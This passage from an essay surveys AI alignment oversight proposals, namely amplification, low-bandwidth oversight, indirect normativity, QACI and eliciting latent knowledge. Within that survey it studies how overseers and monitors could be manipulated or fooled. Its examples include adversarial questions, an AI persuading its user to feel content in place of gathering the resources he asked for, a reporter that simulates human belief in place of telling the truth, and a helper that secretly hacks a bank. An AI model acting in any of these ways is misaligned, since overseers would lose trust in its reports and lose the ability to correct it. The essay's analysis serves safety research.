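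The calculation also assumes that Hugh faced 100 million questions, which would take him 500 years at 30 seconds each. Christiano would instead show him only the questions that look like possible attacks, so the result depends on whoever sorts them. If the sorters overlook half of all attacks, the limit doubles to 6 in 100 million. If real attacks look like nothing the searchers would think of, a deliberate search is no better than drawing questions at random. The searchers' two million questions then count as two million at most, and the limit rises to 3 in 2 million. The search also misses failures that nobody notices, and failures that happen only when Hugh is tired, unless he was tired during the test.

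The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, follows a stricter rule when it studies neural networks. It tries never to assume that a network's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, even when the observed inputs were random.

The stricter rule makes sense when something is choosing the inputs. Suppose one random question in a trillion is an attack. A search of 100 million random questions has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. An optimiser that tries a trillion candidates has a 63% chance, and one that learns from near misses may need far fewer tries. Christiano wanted security amplification because a system working hard to win human approval is likely to find the inputs on which human judgement is unreasonable. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions (27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (100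 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

### What a copy can do with ten words

An optimiser can't exploit a question that the copies can't receive. The safest version of the scheme therefore limits each copy to a fixed list of inputs and lets people check every one. Drawing questions at random wouldn't cover the whole list, because 100 million draws from 100 million equally likely questions would miss about 37% of them.

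William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calls this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only inputs from a finite set, whether they come from the original question or another copy's reply, and passes everything else along unread. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows.

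An overseer limited to 10⁸ possible inputs can see about ten words of typical English, any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or six pixels of a grey image. A limit of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of typical English or 24 pixels. With so few possible inputs, as Saunders points out, developers could record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a lookup table. If a tree of lookup tables can't do a task, a tree of low-bandwidth overseers can't do it either.

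This helps with some kinds of compromised input. Five hundred people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in a year, working only when rested and having others check their answers. Once the table was finished, fatigue and threats could no longer affect the answers. Prejudices shared by everyone who worked on it would remain, and a table of 10³⁰ entries would be far too large for people to fill in.

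When overseers see only small questions, the system loses their tacit knowledge. Wei Dai, who examined Christiano's proposals in long public exchanges, gave the example of translation. A translator who learned French from years of examples can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, but needs to see the whole sentence. If each copy sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse. Christiano concedes that after enough rounds of amplification, the system may contain no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary.

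Errors also become harder to trace. Developers could follow a wrong word in a translation back through the tree to see who supplied it. But if thousands of copies weighed small pieces of evidence for two readings of an ambiguous sentence, there may be no single bad answer to find.

Christiano accepted this limitation. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He thought the main question was whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable together, using outside sources such as human translators to make up for what they had lost. Nobody has shown that they could. He found image recognition encouraging because a system could recognise a cat through a chain of small claims, even though people don't. The claim "it's a cat" can rest on a claim about pointy ears, which rests on a claim about two lines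 meeting at an angle, and so on down to single pixels.

Wei Dai was more worried that helpfulness is also a tacit skill. A helpful person forms a picture of the user, works out what an ambiguous request probably means, and weighs it against things the user would object to. Copies that see only fragments can't use most of this skill, and would tend to take requests literally. If a user asked such a system to make some money, it might secretly hack into a bank without knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a mistake by a system that is still trying to help, and that a reasonably competent system could probably avoid it. The system could also learn about helpfulness from people outside the tree, but Wei Dai pointed out that this raises the same dilemma, because long exchanges might corrupt those people and short ones would leave out what they can't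 put into words.

Low-bandwidth oversight therefore protects Hugh from manipulation by removing context, but an overseer without context is also far from the ideal. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood that Christiano had this version in mind. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to believe in, because people reason normally and developers could try some form of it immediately, but a single corrupted copy could corrupt the others. Saunders warns against assuming that one system has both the common sense of the high-bandwidth version and the security of the low-bandwidth one.

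### Manuals, rulebooks and adversarial questions

An overseer's manual is a compromise between relying on a person's judgment and using a lookup table. A safety team works out how to split questions safely, tests its rules on people and writes them down. Hugh studies the manual and applies it while the team monitors his work. The manual relies on him to handle questions that nobody could list in advance, just as a trained person can translate any ten-word English sentence into German, though nobody could write out translations of them all. A person can also understand a question with a typo, while a table would need a separate entry for it.

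With a manual, the team can check Hugh's decisions against written rules, so it has a good chance of noticing when he is tired or careless. The check can't reveal a mistake in the rules themselves, and every copy of Hugh would share that mistake. Amplification was also attractive partly because the AI would learn how people reason, so researchers wouldn't have to foresee every problem, but the writers of a manual have to foresee a great many.

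In particular, they would have to foresee adversarial questions, which change the goals of the person who reads them and can arise within the tree itself. Suppose a copy uses an automatic theorem prover, and it returns a valid proof that someone will simulate him many times and torture the simulations unless he follows an instruction. Nobody has yet met a convincing threat of this kind, but the copies in a large tree would explore far more ideas than people ever have. A rulebook could forbid open-ended searches and require copies to refuse questions about politics or about threats like this one. Extra copies could read the others' transcripts and remove any copy that seems to have changed sides, though this would roughly double the work.

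These defences leave gaps. A tree that refuses political questions can't help with moral and social problems, where people may need help the most. A rule against dangerous searches doesn't stop an outsider from running one and then sending in a harmless-looking message that leads the tree to the dangerous idea. Some ideas could also take over a tree without any attacker, because human nature leads a copy that receives a slightly garbled version to pass on a cleaner one. Such an idea would probably look like an exaggerated ordinary human enthusiasm, so a copy watching for strange text could easily miss it.

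In practice, "Hugh" would be a group of contractors and researchers who talk to one another. If one of them receives a question meant to bribe or frighten them, they can report it, and developers can train the model not to produce similar ones. This works for attacks that their targets recognise.

### Do people judge well outside familiar ground?

These defences make most sense if people judge sensibly on all but a few dangerous inputs. Wei Dai thinks people "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region", because machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI sincerely trying to help could push people out of that region by giving them power faster than they can mature morally, inventing stronger addictions, or producing wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments.

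If this is true, the 100-million-question test would be reassuring for the wrong reason. People would invent most of the questions, so the test would mainly cover familiar subjects, where people judge well.

Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks. He expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people can also reason explicitly and know what they don't know, which should help them notice when something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training data.

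Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe. He gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of people exploiting this weakness in others, and expected a powerful optimiser to exploit it better. Shah largely accepted that arguments could be both wrong and extremely persuasive, though he found the case less clear-cut for humans than for machines.

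People also disagree about whether intuition should check reasoning or the reverse. cousin_it trusted gut feeling more, arguing that if a grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people, people rightly feel that it is wrong. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Few people have an intuition that deserves much trust about whether it is acceptable to save the game and switch it off if nobody ever plans to resume it, and always leaving it running could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

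Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about how important and tractable the problem is compared with others. He also thought that the remedies differ a good deal from those for machine-learning systems, and that he could contribute more by working on AI that tries to do what its user wants.

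Christiano separates two human roles in amplification. Overseers train the system, and developers can select and train them and restrict what they read. Users are the people whose wishes the finished AI serves, and no trained overseer can replace them. Limiting overseers to small questions protects them, but it doesn't protect a user whose values an AI changes through persuasion. Wei Dai expects rival AIs to attempt such manipulation deliberately, and to find it easier than defending against it. An attacker only has to measure whether the target behaves as intended, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

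For this reason, Wei Dai proposed an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people, such as a computer emulation of someone living in a safe and familiar virtual environment. Such an emulation would be impractical at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people, treating what they say as the best available evidence of what the idealised ones would say. If the real people later became corrupted, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them. When Wei Dai asked whether amplification could produce an AI that takes its corrections from an idealised human instead of a real one, Christiano said yes.

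## A human defined from a recorded snapshot

An AI that answers to an idealised person, as Wei Dai suggested, needs a precise definition of that person. Two proposals record a real person once and define the ideal as whatever that person would conclude in a hypothetical situation. The AI only has to make good guesses about how the situation would end, not simulate it exactly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this kind of definition to the number of primes below some enormous limit, which takes one line to define but is very hard to calculate.

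### Christiano's 2012 formalisation

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition with three parts:

- H is a model of one person's brain. Developers record neuroimaging data from Hugh, for example, and define H as the simplest program that reproduces the data.
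- T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory, which H can program.
- U is a number that H outputs after working with T for as long as H likes. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect U because H can use T to simulate the AI, watch what it does and choose the number accordingly. In the discussion of his post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that H could steer the AI in detail this way, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of system. The AI would not need to know U exactly. People can already tell that torturing humans would probably make U low, and Christiano hoped that an AI that reasons as well as people could tell too.

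Even with an ideal computer, H could accidentally start a program that never finished, and U would then never get a value. T could stop any program after a million years, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually, which rules out a fixed limit. A commenter suggested letting H use T to check in advance whether a program would ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program, but T only needs a mathematical definition.

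Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way to control AI and wouldn't have wanted anyone to run an AI with this goal. He offered it as the first precisely specified goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. With catastrophe threatening, he preferred to leave the philosophy to H, who would have more time. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objected that this hands the whole problem to simulated people. It proposed using neuroscience to find out how humans make choices, then idealising that procedure by its own standards. But researchers would then need a theory of how a flawed decision-maker should correct itself, which is the kind of problem Christiano hoped to leave to H.

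### Centuries with an unlimited computer

The real overseer in this scheme is Hugh on the day of the scan, and the idealised overseer is Hugh after perhaps centuries of reflection. Whether he is a better overseer by then depends on how that time affects him. One commenter imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer a single moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite.

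Christiano replied that H would have far better conditions than the prisoner. H would probably start by building an extremely pleasant place to work, and then create a community of colleagues. The colleagues could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth.

Other commenters doubted that one person could manage this. H would have to create a productive society from nothing while keeping everyone's values, including H's own, from drifting. Small early decisions about the environment could greatly affect later ones. H might begin by simulating an attractive companion and then put off the question indefinitely. A decent person might also refuse to simulate a world like Earth because of the suffering in it.

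Christiano himself also raised the problem that anyone with infinitely powerful computers would soon realise that their situation was hypothetical. He expected this to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's real values are partly selfish, as another commenter pointed out, the simulated people might even direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans outside.

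The designers also have to decide which parts of Hugh's life to simulate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so the designers might leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what hunger feels like may be part of what makes people care about others. As a compromise, the designers could let H get hungry but not let H make decisions until after eating. Each such choice could change the outcome over hundreds of simulated years, so the designers' own ethical views would enter the definition through what look like technical details.

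### A question, a day and an answer

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), devised by Tamsin Leake of the alignment research group Orthogonal, avoids the long isolation. Before the AI does anything else, it sends a large file of random text to its user's computer. The user opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The AI then pursues a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else. The answer to the random text matters little, because the recording mainly marks where in the world a question goes in and a person's answer comes out.

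Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, express the goal mathematically. In simplified notation, it uses four functions:

1. Split(w) = (q, rest) separates a state of the world w into the question file q and everything else, including the user.
2. Join(q′, rest) = w′ puts the world back together with a different question q′ in the file.
3. Ask(q′) = r finds the user's answer r in the future of w′.
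4. Score(a) = [Ask(q\*)](a), where q\* is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The user's answer is a formula that gives each possible action a score.

The AI chooses the action it expects to score highest. Because q′ replaces the original file bit for bit, it must be the same length, so a short request needs padding with zeros.

A user probably can't write such a formula in a day, but one query can continue the work of another. The first user receives q₁ and answers r₁ = Ask(q₁). The second receives r₁ as the question and answers r₂ = Ask(r₁). This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase that means the work is finished. A chain of 365 queries contains a year of thought, but each query starts with the same user on the same day, who knows about the earlier work only from the answer passed along. That answer can also include software that each user improves for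 the next.

If the user can request several queries at once, the chain becomes a question tree like the one in HCH. One user could ask for fifty chains that start from different prompts, and a later user could combine the results. Each answer depends only on earlier ones, so the tree avoids the self-confirming solutions that HCH allows. A very persuasive mistake could still pass from one user to the next.

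### Finding the right person in the data

Both proposals assume that the mathematics picks out the intended person. Christiano has argued that the complexity of a brain makes this more likely, because a slightly wrong simulation of a brain makes bad predictions, so observations of the person should quickly rule it out.

However, a program can fit every observation and still be the wrong one. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes two ways this could happen. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces Hugh's brain scans may describe the whole universe, with no separate model of Hugh to connect to T. The data could also come from a simulation run by someone with far greater resources. The simulator could control the experiment's results without Hugh or the developers noticing, and so influence which "Hugh" the definition selects.

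QACI has a similar problem because it finds the functions Split and Join by searching through possible programs, and it gives simpler ones more weight. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the mathematics, lists several ways the search could fail. Many pairs of programs would find the original file correctly but produce garbage when given a different question, and the garbage could outweigh the user's answers. An adversary, perhaps in the distant future, could also create records that match the original file and answer in the user's place. If each extra bit of description halves a candidate's weight, an adversary whose record takes 20 fewer bits to describe outweighs the real user by about a million to one.

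Leake and Persson include several defences. When a pair of programs works in more than one place, the definition selects the place closest in time, so the original should be chosen over a copy planted much later. The definition also favours altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one. The answer must carry a signature that people can calculate but the AI can't, for example because it requires a quantum computer and the AI has only ordinary ones. The signature should keep the search from selecting a program that makes up the answer instead of finding it in the world.

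The earlier sketch also contains a simple consistency check, in which the user compares two actions twice, once in the order (a, b) and once as (b, a). If the user picks the same action both times, the answers are more likely to reflect a real preference than to be garbage. Random output would pass half the time, so the check is informative only over many pairs. An adversary with a definite goal or a user with a fixed prejudice would pass every time.

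Nobody can test the full definition by running it, because it involves a search through all possible programs. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the definition only has to point to human values, and that a sufficiently capable AI will work out what those values are. This answers the objection about computing power but not the location problem, because the definition could point just as precisely to an adversary as to the user.

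### What a finished recording can't be talked into

If the search finds the right person, the recording is a strong protection against later manipulation. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI that learns values by questioning people could steer their answers, for example by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or using ambiguous wording and leading questions. In both snapshot proposals, the AI's goal refers to a person as they were before the AI began to act, so flattering or threatening Hugh afterwards doesn't change what the recorded Hugh would have said.

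The recording also preserves whatever was wrong with Hugh at the time, such as fatigue. In Christiano's version, a tired H can sleep and then spend centuries on the question, though H may have made some important choices before resting. In QACI, every query starts on the same morning, so one bad night's sleep affects the whole chain, as it does in HCH.

Deception is harder to undo. Suppose someone had convinced Hugh before the recording that a group of people was dangerous. H has unlimited computing power but cannot observe the real world, so H would have to doubt the claim first and then find a way to test it by simulation. A QACI user could check the claim against ordinary sources during the day, but only if they thought to. In either scheme, bias that Hugh doesn't recognise would affect his first choices, including whom to simulate as colleagues and which prompts to pass on.

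Developers could record many people on many days and have the definition select a recording at random. This might expose fatigue and personal prejudices, but not beliefs that everyone shared at the time. A recording can also become outdated. One commenter asked what happens when humanity later changes a great deal, and the only answer available was that H could simulate such changes and account for them.

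### Could the AI still influence the answer?

The AI might influence the hypothetical person, H, even though it can't send them a message. H can simulate the AI to decide what number to output, so the choices H predicts the AI will make affect H's decision. An AI that understood this could adopt a policy designed to make H output an easily achieved goal. Philosophers call this kind of influence acausal because no signal passes between the AI and H. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter called this possibility a strong argument against the whole approach.

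The reply was that the AI has no power over a person who doesn't listen to it. H should receive no outside input and should avoid simulating the AI or running any other dangerous program on T. Once H and H's colleagues understood the subject well enough, they could decide whether to study the AI safely. On this view, careful people can avoid the danger, but only if H recognises it early. This approach also postpones one of the main attractions of Christiano's version, that H can watch the AI's reasoning and reward it accordingly.

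*An argument against indirect normativity* reports a related objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post doesn't explain the objection, but the replies discuss blackmail by distant agents who can predict how the AI or the simulated people will respond to threats. One reply argued that any AI that gives in to credible threats is vulnerable, however its goal is defined. Another expected the simulated researchers to notice the problem and refuse to bargain until they knew how, but thought the AI might lose to the blackmailers before the researchers finished.

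### Why Christiano now prefers people in the real world

Christiano later said he moved away from the 2012 definition mainly because an AI might be capable enough to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract goal. A commenter had illustrated this problem in 2012 by imagining that the developers replace Hugh's brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but can't feasibly be reversed. The definition could still recover the data by trying every possibility, so U would be the same number. People could still tell that torture would make U low, because they know where the data came from, but an AI with only the formula could not.

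His second, smaller concern was that the hypothetical people would be very unlike real ones, and might reach bad conclusions or simply different ones. He would rather define the goal through people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI. The AI should find such people easier to predict, and ideally none of them would conclude that they exist only to define a goal. QACI's users live in an ordinary room but don't meet this last condition. The real file contained random text, so any user who finds a sensible question in it can work out that they are hypothetical.

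In Christiano's later version, people gradually pass the judgement on to slightly later versions of themselves.

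## Comparing the overseer with other possible versions of the same person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) replaced the simulated thinker of Christiano's 2012 proposal with people who might really exist, the versions of Hugh that could result from different actions by his AI. Today's Hugh picks the version he would most trust, that version picks another, and the AI acts on the judgement of the last one. Comparing the versions can also expose manipulation, because a manipulated Hugh is likely to reach a conclusion that most other possible Hughs would reject. Both ideas need an AI that gives true answers about what would happen to each version.

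### Direct translators and human simulators

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report the information it has, including facts that people can't see. Christiano and colleagues explain it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating. Some sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks just as good as one where the diamond is safe.

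To predict the video correctly, the model has to account for the tampering, so the information must be somewhere inside it. Developers could add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly when events are too complicated for people to follow.

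At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the model's own picture of events into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The human simulator therefore reproduces the real overseer's lack of context, while the direct translator supplies facts that the idealised overseer would have.

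Compromised input favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If people confidently mislabel a training case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better. Even one such label in a billion could matter. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure another is better, and having an AI critic point out ways the person might be wrong.

They also suggest that developers find the bad labels by collecting questions on which the two kinds of reporter disagree, then calculating which training labels most influence the answers. If a handful of labels determines those answers, people can recheck or discard them. This works only if training on the remaining labels would favour the direct translator, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

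The appendices rely on a modest form of ELK, which covers only questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. Nobody expects a reason for such a choice, so an AI that attributes it to chance has done well enough. But if the machines have replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls capital cities and make him answer "Paris", an AI that gives his schooling as the reason has failed.

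Narrow ELK can therefore reveal that someone has replaced Bob's memory, but it may miss a manipulator who acts only through events that people would attribute to chance.

### A chain of delegates

Hugh can't simply ask his AI which action is best for the distant future. Narrow ELK doesn't cover that question, and he may lack the concepts to understand the answer. He might one day have to decide, for example, whether an alien form of life matters morally. The delegation chain needs him to judge only what happens to him in the near future:

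1. Hugh looks at the people he could be tomorrow. In one possible world, the AI locks the door and he has dinner. In another, it leaves the door unlocked and he misses a meal. He asks the AI what happened to each version and picks the one whose decisions he would trust most, called H₁.
2. H₁ picks H₂ from the same set of possible worlds. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what he would ask and whom he would choose.
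3. H₂ picks H₃, and the chain continues for a long time.
4. The last delegate, H_limit, judges the actions that the AI could take today. The AI takes the one it predicts he would like best.

Hugh will usually choose a version of himself from the near future, since he has good reason to trust someone so similar. He can choose someone else, for instance if he is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Because the future is uncertain, he would choose between probability distributions over people, and the AI would have to combine the views of everyone who might be the next delegate.

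The scheme's information about real people consists of Hugh's judgements today and the AI's predictions of later judgements. Its idealised overseer, H_limit, has had more time to reflect, and the people before him chose futures in which they were fed, safe and able to think. HCH provides only the extra reflection.

Small mistakes could still add up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending Hugh permanently in a bad direction, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 84%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run the same risk in ordinary life, where today's choices affect who they become tomorrow. That is a fair reply for accidental mistakes, but in ordinary life no powerful optimiser is searching for the choices most likely to lead Hugh astray.

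The AI only needs to recognise that H_limit would be unhappy to find himself powerless, not predict his opinions in detail. That is enough to make it keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they have decided what they want. Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI can do this while competing with other AI systems, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly.

Wei Dai doubted that the predictions would be good enough. Hugh's favourite delegate might live in a world that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can become powerful without learning to predict people in unlikely worlds. Christiano answered that he meant delegates very similar to the people who would actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. This makes the predictions easier but rules out delegates who have become much wiser through experiences that no real person is likely to have.

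### Three paperclip lovers in a thousand

Suppose a brilliant marketer wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible, and shows Hugh a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, Hugh decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. Every step of his thinking looks normal to him. If the AI serves this later Hugh, it has no reason to warn today's Hugh about the advertisement.

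Christiano and colleagues use the fact that manipulation is rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully, and they don't ask the AI to recognise it. Hugh could have seen many other advertisements, and he had no strong preference among them in advance.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of Hugh, each of whom sees a different advertisement. All of them eat, sleep and stay healthy, so today's Hugh would be equally happy to delegate to any of them. Five years later, 3 of them love paperclips and give a world devoted to making them a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 997 think that world would be terrible and give it a 0. If the marketer makes sure that the real Hugh is one of the 3, an AI that asks only him gets a score of 1, while an AI that averages over all the versions gets 3/1,000, or 0.003.

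The average stays the same whichever advertisement the marketer picks, so the marketer gains nothing by picking well. The AI also has a reason to keep Hugh away from the advertisement, because it leads to a world with a very low score.

If developers wanted to know whether somebody had manipulated Hugh, they would need more than the 3 in 1,000. Suppose they had thought there was a 1% chance that a marketer was choosing Hugh's advertisements, and that such a marketer would always succeed. Finding that Hugh loves paperclips raises this to about 77%:

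0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.003) ≈ 0.77

An initial probability of only 1 in 10,000 rises to about 3%. Hugh has opinions on thousands of subjects, and a few will be very unusual by chance. The averaging method avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding whether anyone interfered.

The method has other weaknesses. A prejudice that Hugh has today, or a lie he heard last week, will probably affect all 1,000 versions, so comparing them won't reveal it. An attacker who influences every advertisement could also change the average. And if three of the versions learned an important truth from something they saw, the others would outvote them, just as they outvote the paperclip lovers.

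### Worlds that the AI may never consider

To compare 1,000 Hughs, the AI has to predict what would have happened to each. This is fairly easy if the worlds differ only in the AI's own actions, because the AI already predicts the results of many possible actions before choosing one. Prediction is harder if the worlds differ in what someone else does, as with the marketer.

Christiano and colleagues hope that the defender can use the same abilities as the attacker. To find an advertisement that works, the marketer must predict how Hugh would respond to many candidates. An equally capable AI on Hugh's side could make similar predictions and find that most advertisements don't make him love paperclips.

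However, the AI might predict, without thinking about any particular advertisement, that the marketer will probably get Hugh to love paperclips, just as someone can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. It would then have no list of the other advertisements Hugh might have seen. Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI could use the same general reasoning to estimate roughly what would have happened if no one had been trying to influence Hugh. They call this plausible but far from certain.

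The delegation chain requires similar answers, such as what Hugh would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Any AI that makes long-term plans must consider such possibilities at least implicitly, but it may not be able to report them. Even a complete solution to narrow ELK might therefore not be enough to run the comparison.

### When the healthy version is the odd one out

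Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the comparison works perfectly but gives the wrong result. Suppose people need a particular mixture of gases to think well. A slightly different mixture causes no obvious symptoms but slowly damages their judgement, and even when the effects matter, they are too subtle for an outside observer to notice.

Suppose 1,000 Hughs each breathe a different mixture. Perhaps 950 of them slowly lose their judgement and reach strange conclusions, while 50, including the one who breathes ordinary air, stay well. If all of them look equally healthy to today's Hugh, the method favours the conclusions of the 950. It doesn't distinguish conclusions that are rare because somebody manipulated Hugh from those that are rare because good judgement needs rare conditions.

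The proposed answer is to trust the average unless there is a good argument for an exception. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions in which people have always lived. Breathing ordinary air is such a situation, so the AI should give more weight to the Hugh who breathes it, even if it doesn't know how the other mixtures affect the brain. The AI can keep people in familiar conditions where possible, shield them from some changes, and agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly.

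A simpler exception would favour whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the AI. Christiano and colleagues reject this because the marketer may already be at work in that world, which would make the paperclip advertisement the default.

The proposed answer works well for air because people know what ordinary air is. It is less clear which familiar conditions a person needs in order to think well about new technology or a new moral question. People have also always lived with hunger, disease and superstition, so someone has to decide which parts of the past to preserve. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a general problem of rapid change rather than a problem with AI alignment. They expect slow, cautious steps to be good enough at first, since air is not an intelligent adversary.

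### Judging a future from outside it

Hugh's own AI might also manipulate him. Suppose he asks it to build up resources for him. It could spend ten years earning money in a competitive economy, or it could earn very little and persuade Hugh that he has everything he could want. If the AI's score depends on how happy the future Hugh is with the result, persuasion may be the easier way to score highly.

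Christiano and colleagues therefore keep the people who evaluate a future separate from the people who live in it. A Hugh from a third possible future would judge both plans by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen under each. He would learn that one plan leaves its Hugh with money and the other leaves its Hugh poor but contented. Talking the poor Hugh into contentment can't raise that plan's score, because he doesn't score it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of separation decoupling and have analysed it mathematically.

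The evaluators may not want the same things as the people whose lives they judge. Wei Dai also asked how the AI could get H_limit's opinion about today's decision, since H_limit would be busy with his own life. Developers could define his opinion as what a copy of him in a virtual environment would think after hearing about today's situation, but the copy would then know that he wasn't in the real world, which Christiano had wanted to avoid.

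Christiano replied that each person should ideally say only what they want their own future to look like, much as they would give instructions to their AI. If the AI finds it can't carry out those wishes because it gathered too few resources earlier, it considers a different path starting from an earlier point. The people don't have to know about this.

Christiano admitted that this probably couldn't work in its strongest form. Someone might grow wiser and realise that an event in their past was bad, but keep quiet because correcting it would mean they never existed. People might also look for signs that a possible future is their own, and rate that future higher. The AI would then have little reason to go back and choose a better path, and so little reason to gather resources. He saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation between evaluators and inhabitants, though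 he thought many other ways of defining human values had a worse version of this problem.

### Manipulation that looks like ordinary philosophy

Ten-second advertisements are easier to compare than long conversations about morality. Wei Dai imagined telling his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps over a very long period, to convince him of some moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends. The assistant would avoid anything that Christiano's own AI might flag. Wei Dai asked how that AI could tell these messages from a sincere conversation.

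Wei Dai considered an AI that models what an uncompromised version of him might say and flags anything unusual. Such an AI could also flag a sincere change of mind. If he came to an unexpected conclusion, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would get him flagged by Christiano's AI. Moral progress would then depend on what these filters predicted people would think. If the predictions were wrong, people might no longer trust each other enough to improve the filters together.

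Christiano said he would look at the effect of a message instead of judging the sender. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker produces many messages and sends the one most likely to work, an equally capable defender can also predict how well it will work. The defender could then measure how far the message moves someone away from the conclusion they would reach through idealised deliberation.

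Wei Dai asked how an AI could calculate that distance. Christiano answered with a simplified case that has three quantities:

- X is the judgement that Christiano would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement he actually reaches in the real world.
- X″ is his AI's best guess about X after it has seen X′.

An attacker sends a message M to change X′, hoping that X″ will change too. Suppose the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent M. If M predictably adds 20 points to Christiano's opinion of a moral theory, the AI can subtract those 20 points. More generally, if I is all the information that the AI and the attacker share, the AI's best guess is X″ = E[X | I, X′], the expected value of X given that information and Christiano's actual judgement. Before Christiano reads the message, the expected value of that guess is

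E[X″ | I] = E[X | I]

The right-hand side is what the AI would have guessed without hearing from Christiano. His judgement may still move the guess up or down, but the attacker can't predict which. The attack can only do damage by making X′ less informative, and the AI can also take that into account.

Christiano listed several ways in which reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, so nobody knows how to calculate X. An AI that defers to Christiano would also do more than treat his opinion as evidence. And attackers may know things about other people that his AI doesn't.

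The difficulty is clearest when an attacker sends only natural-sounding messages. Suppose half the things a sincere person might say favour the theory. An attacker who thinks of four of them and sends the most favourable will send one that favours the theory about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Each message could easily have come from a sincere person. After ten messages, though, the attacker has an 87% chance of having favoured the theory at least nine times, compared with about 1% for someone who picks what to say at random. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few messages and treat further ones with suspicion.

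But someone with good reasons to believe the theory would produce the same pattern. Christiano acknowledged that the defender doesn't see the messages the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell a biased selection from a sound argument. In the paperclip example, the AI could compare Hugh with versions who saw the other advertisements, but in a conversation only the attacker knows what the alternatives were. Christiano thought the problem arises only when the right answer depends on things other people know but you and your AI don't, or when you have chosen to rely on other people's judgement.

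Wei Dai had such questions in mind. The attack might rest on a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false, because nobody yet knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. Christiano proposed postponing difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period of rapid technological change is over. He was less sure that people would wait, since they might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from manipulation in those arguments.

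Postponing a decision seems sensible when it can wait. But postponement doesn't give an AI a way to measure how far a person's deliberation deviates from the idealised version, so it doesn't protect anyone who has to settle a moral question now.

### ELK in 2025 and 2026

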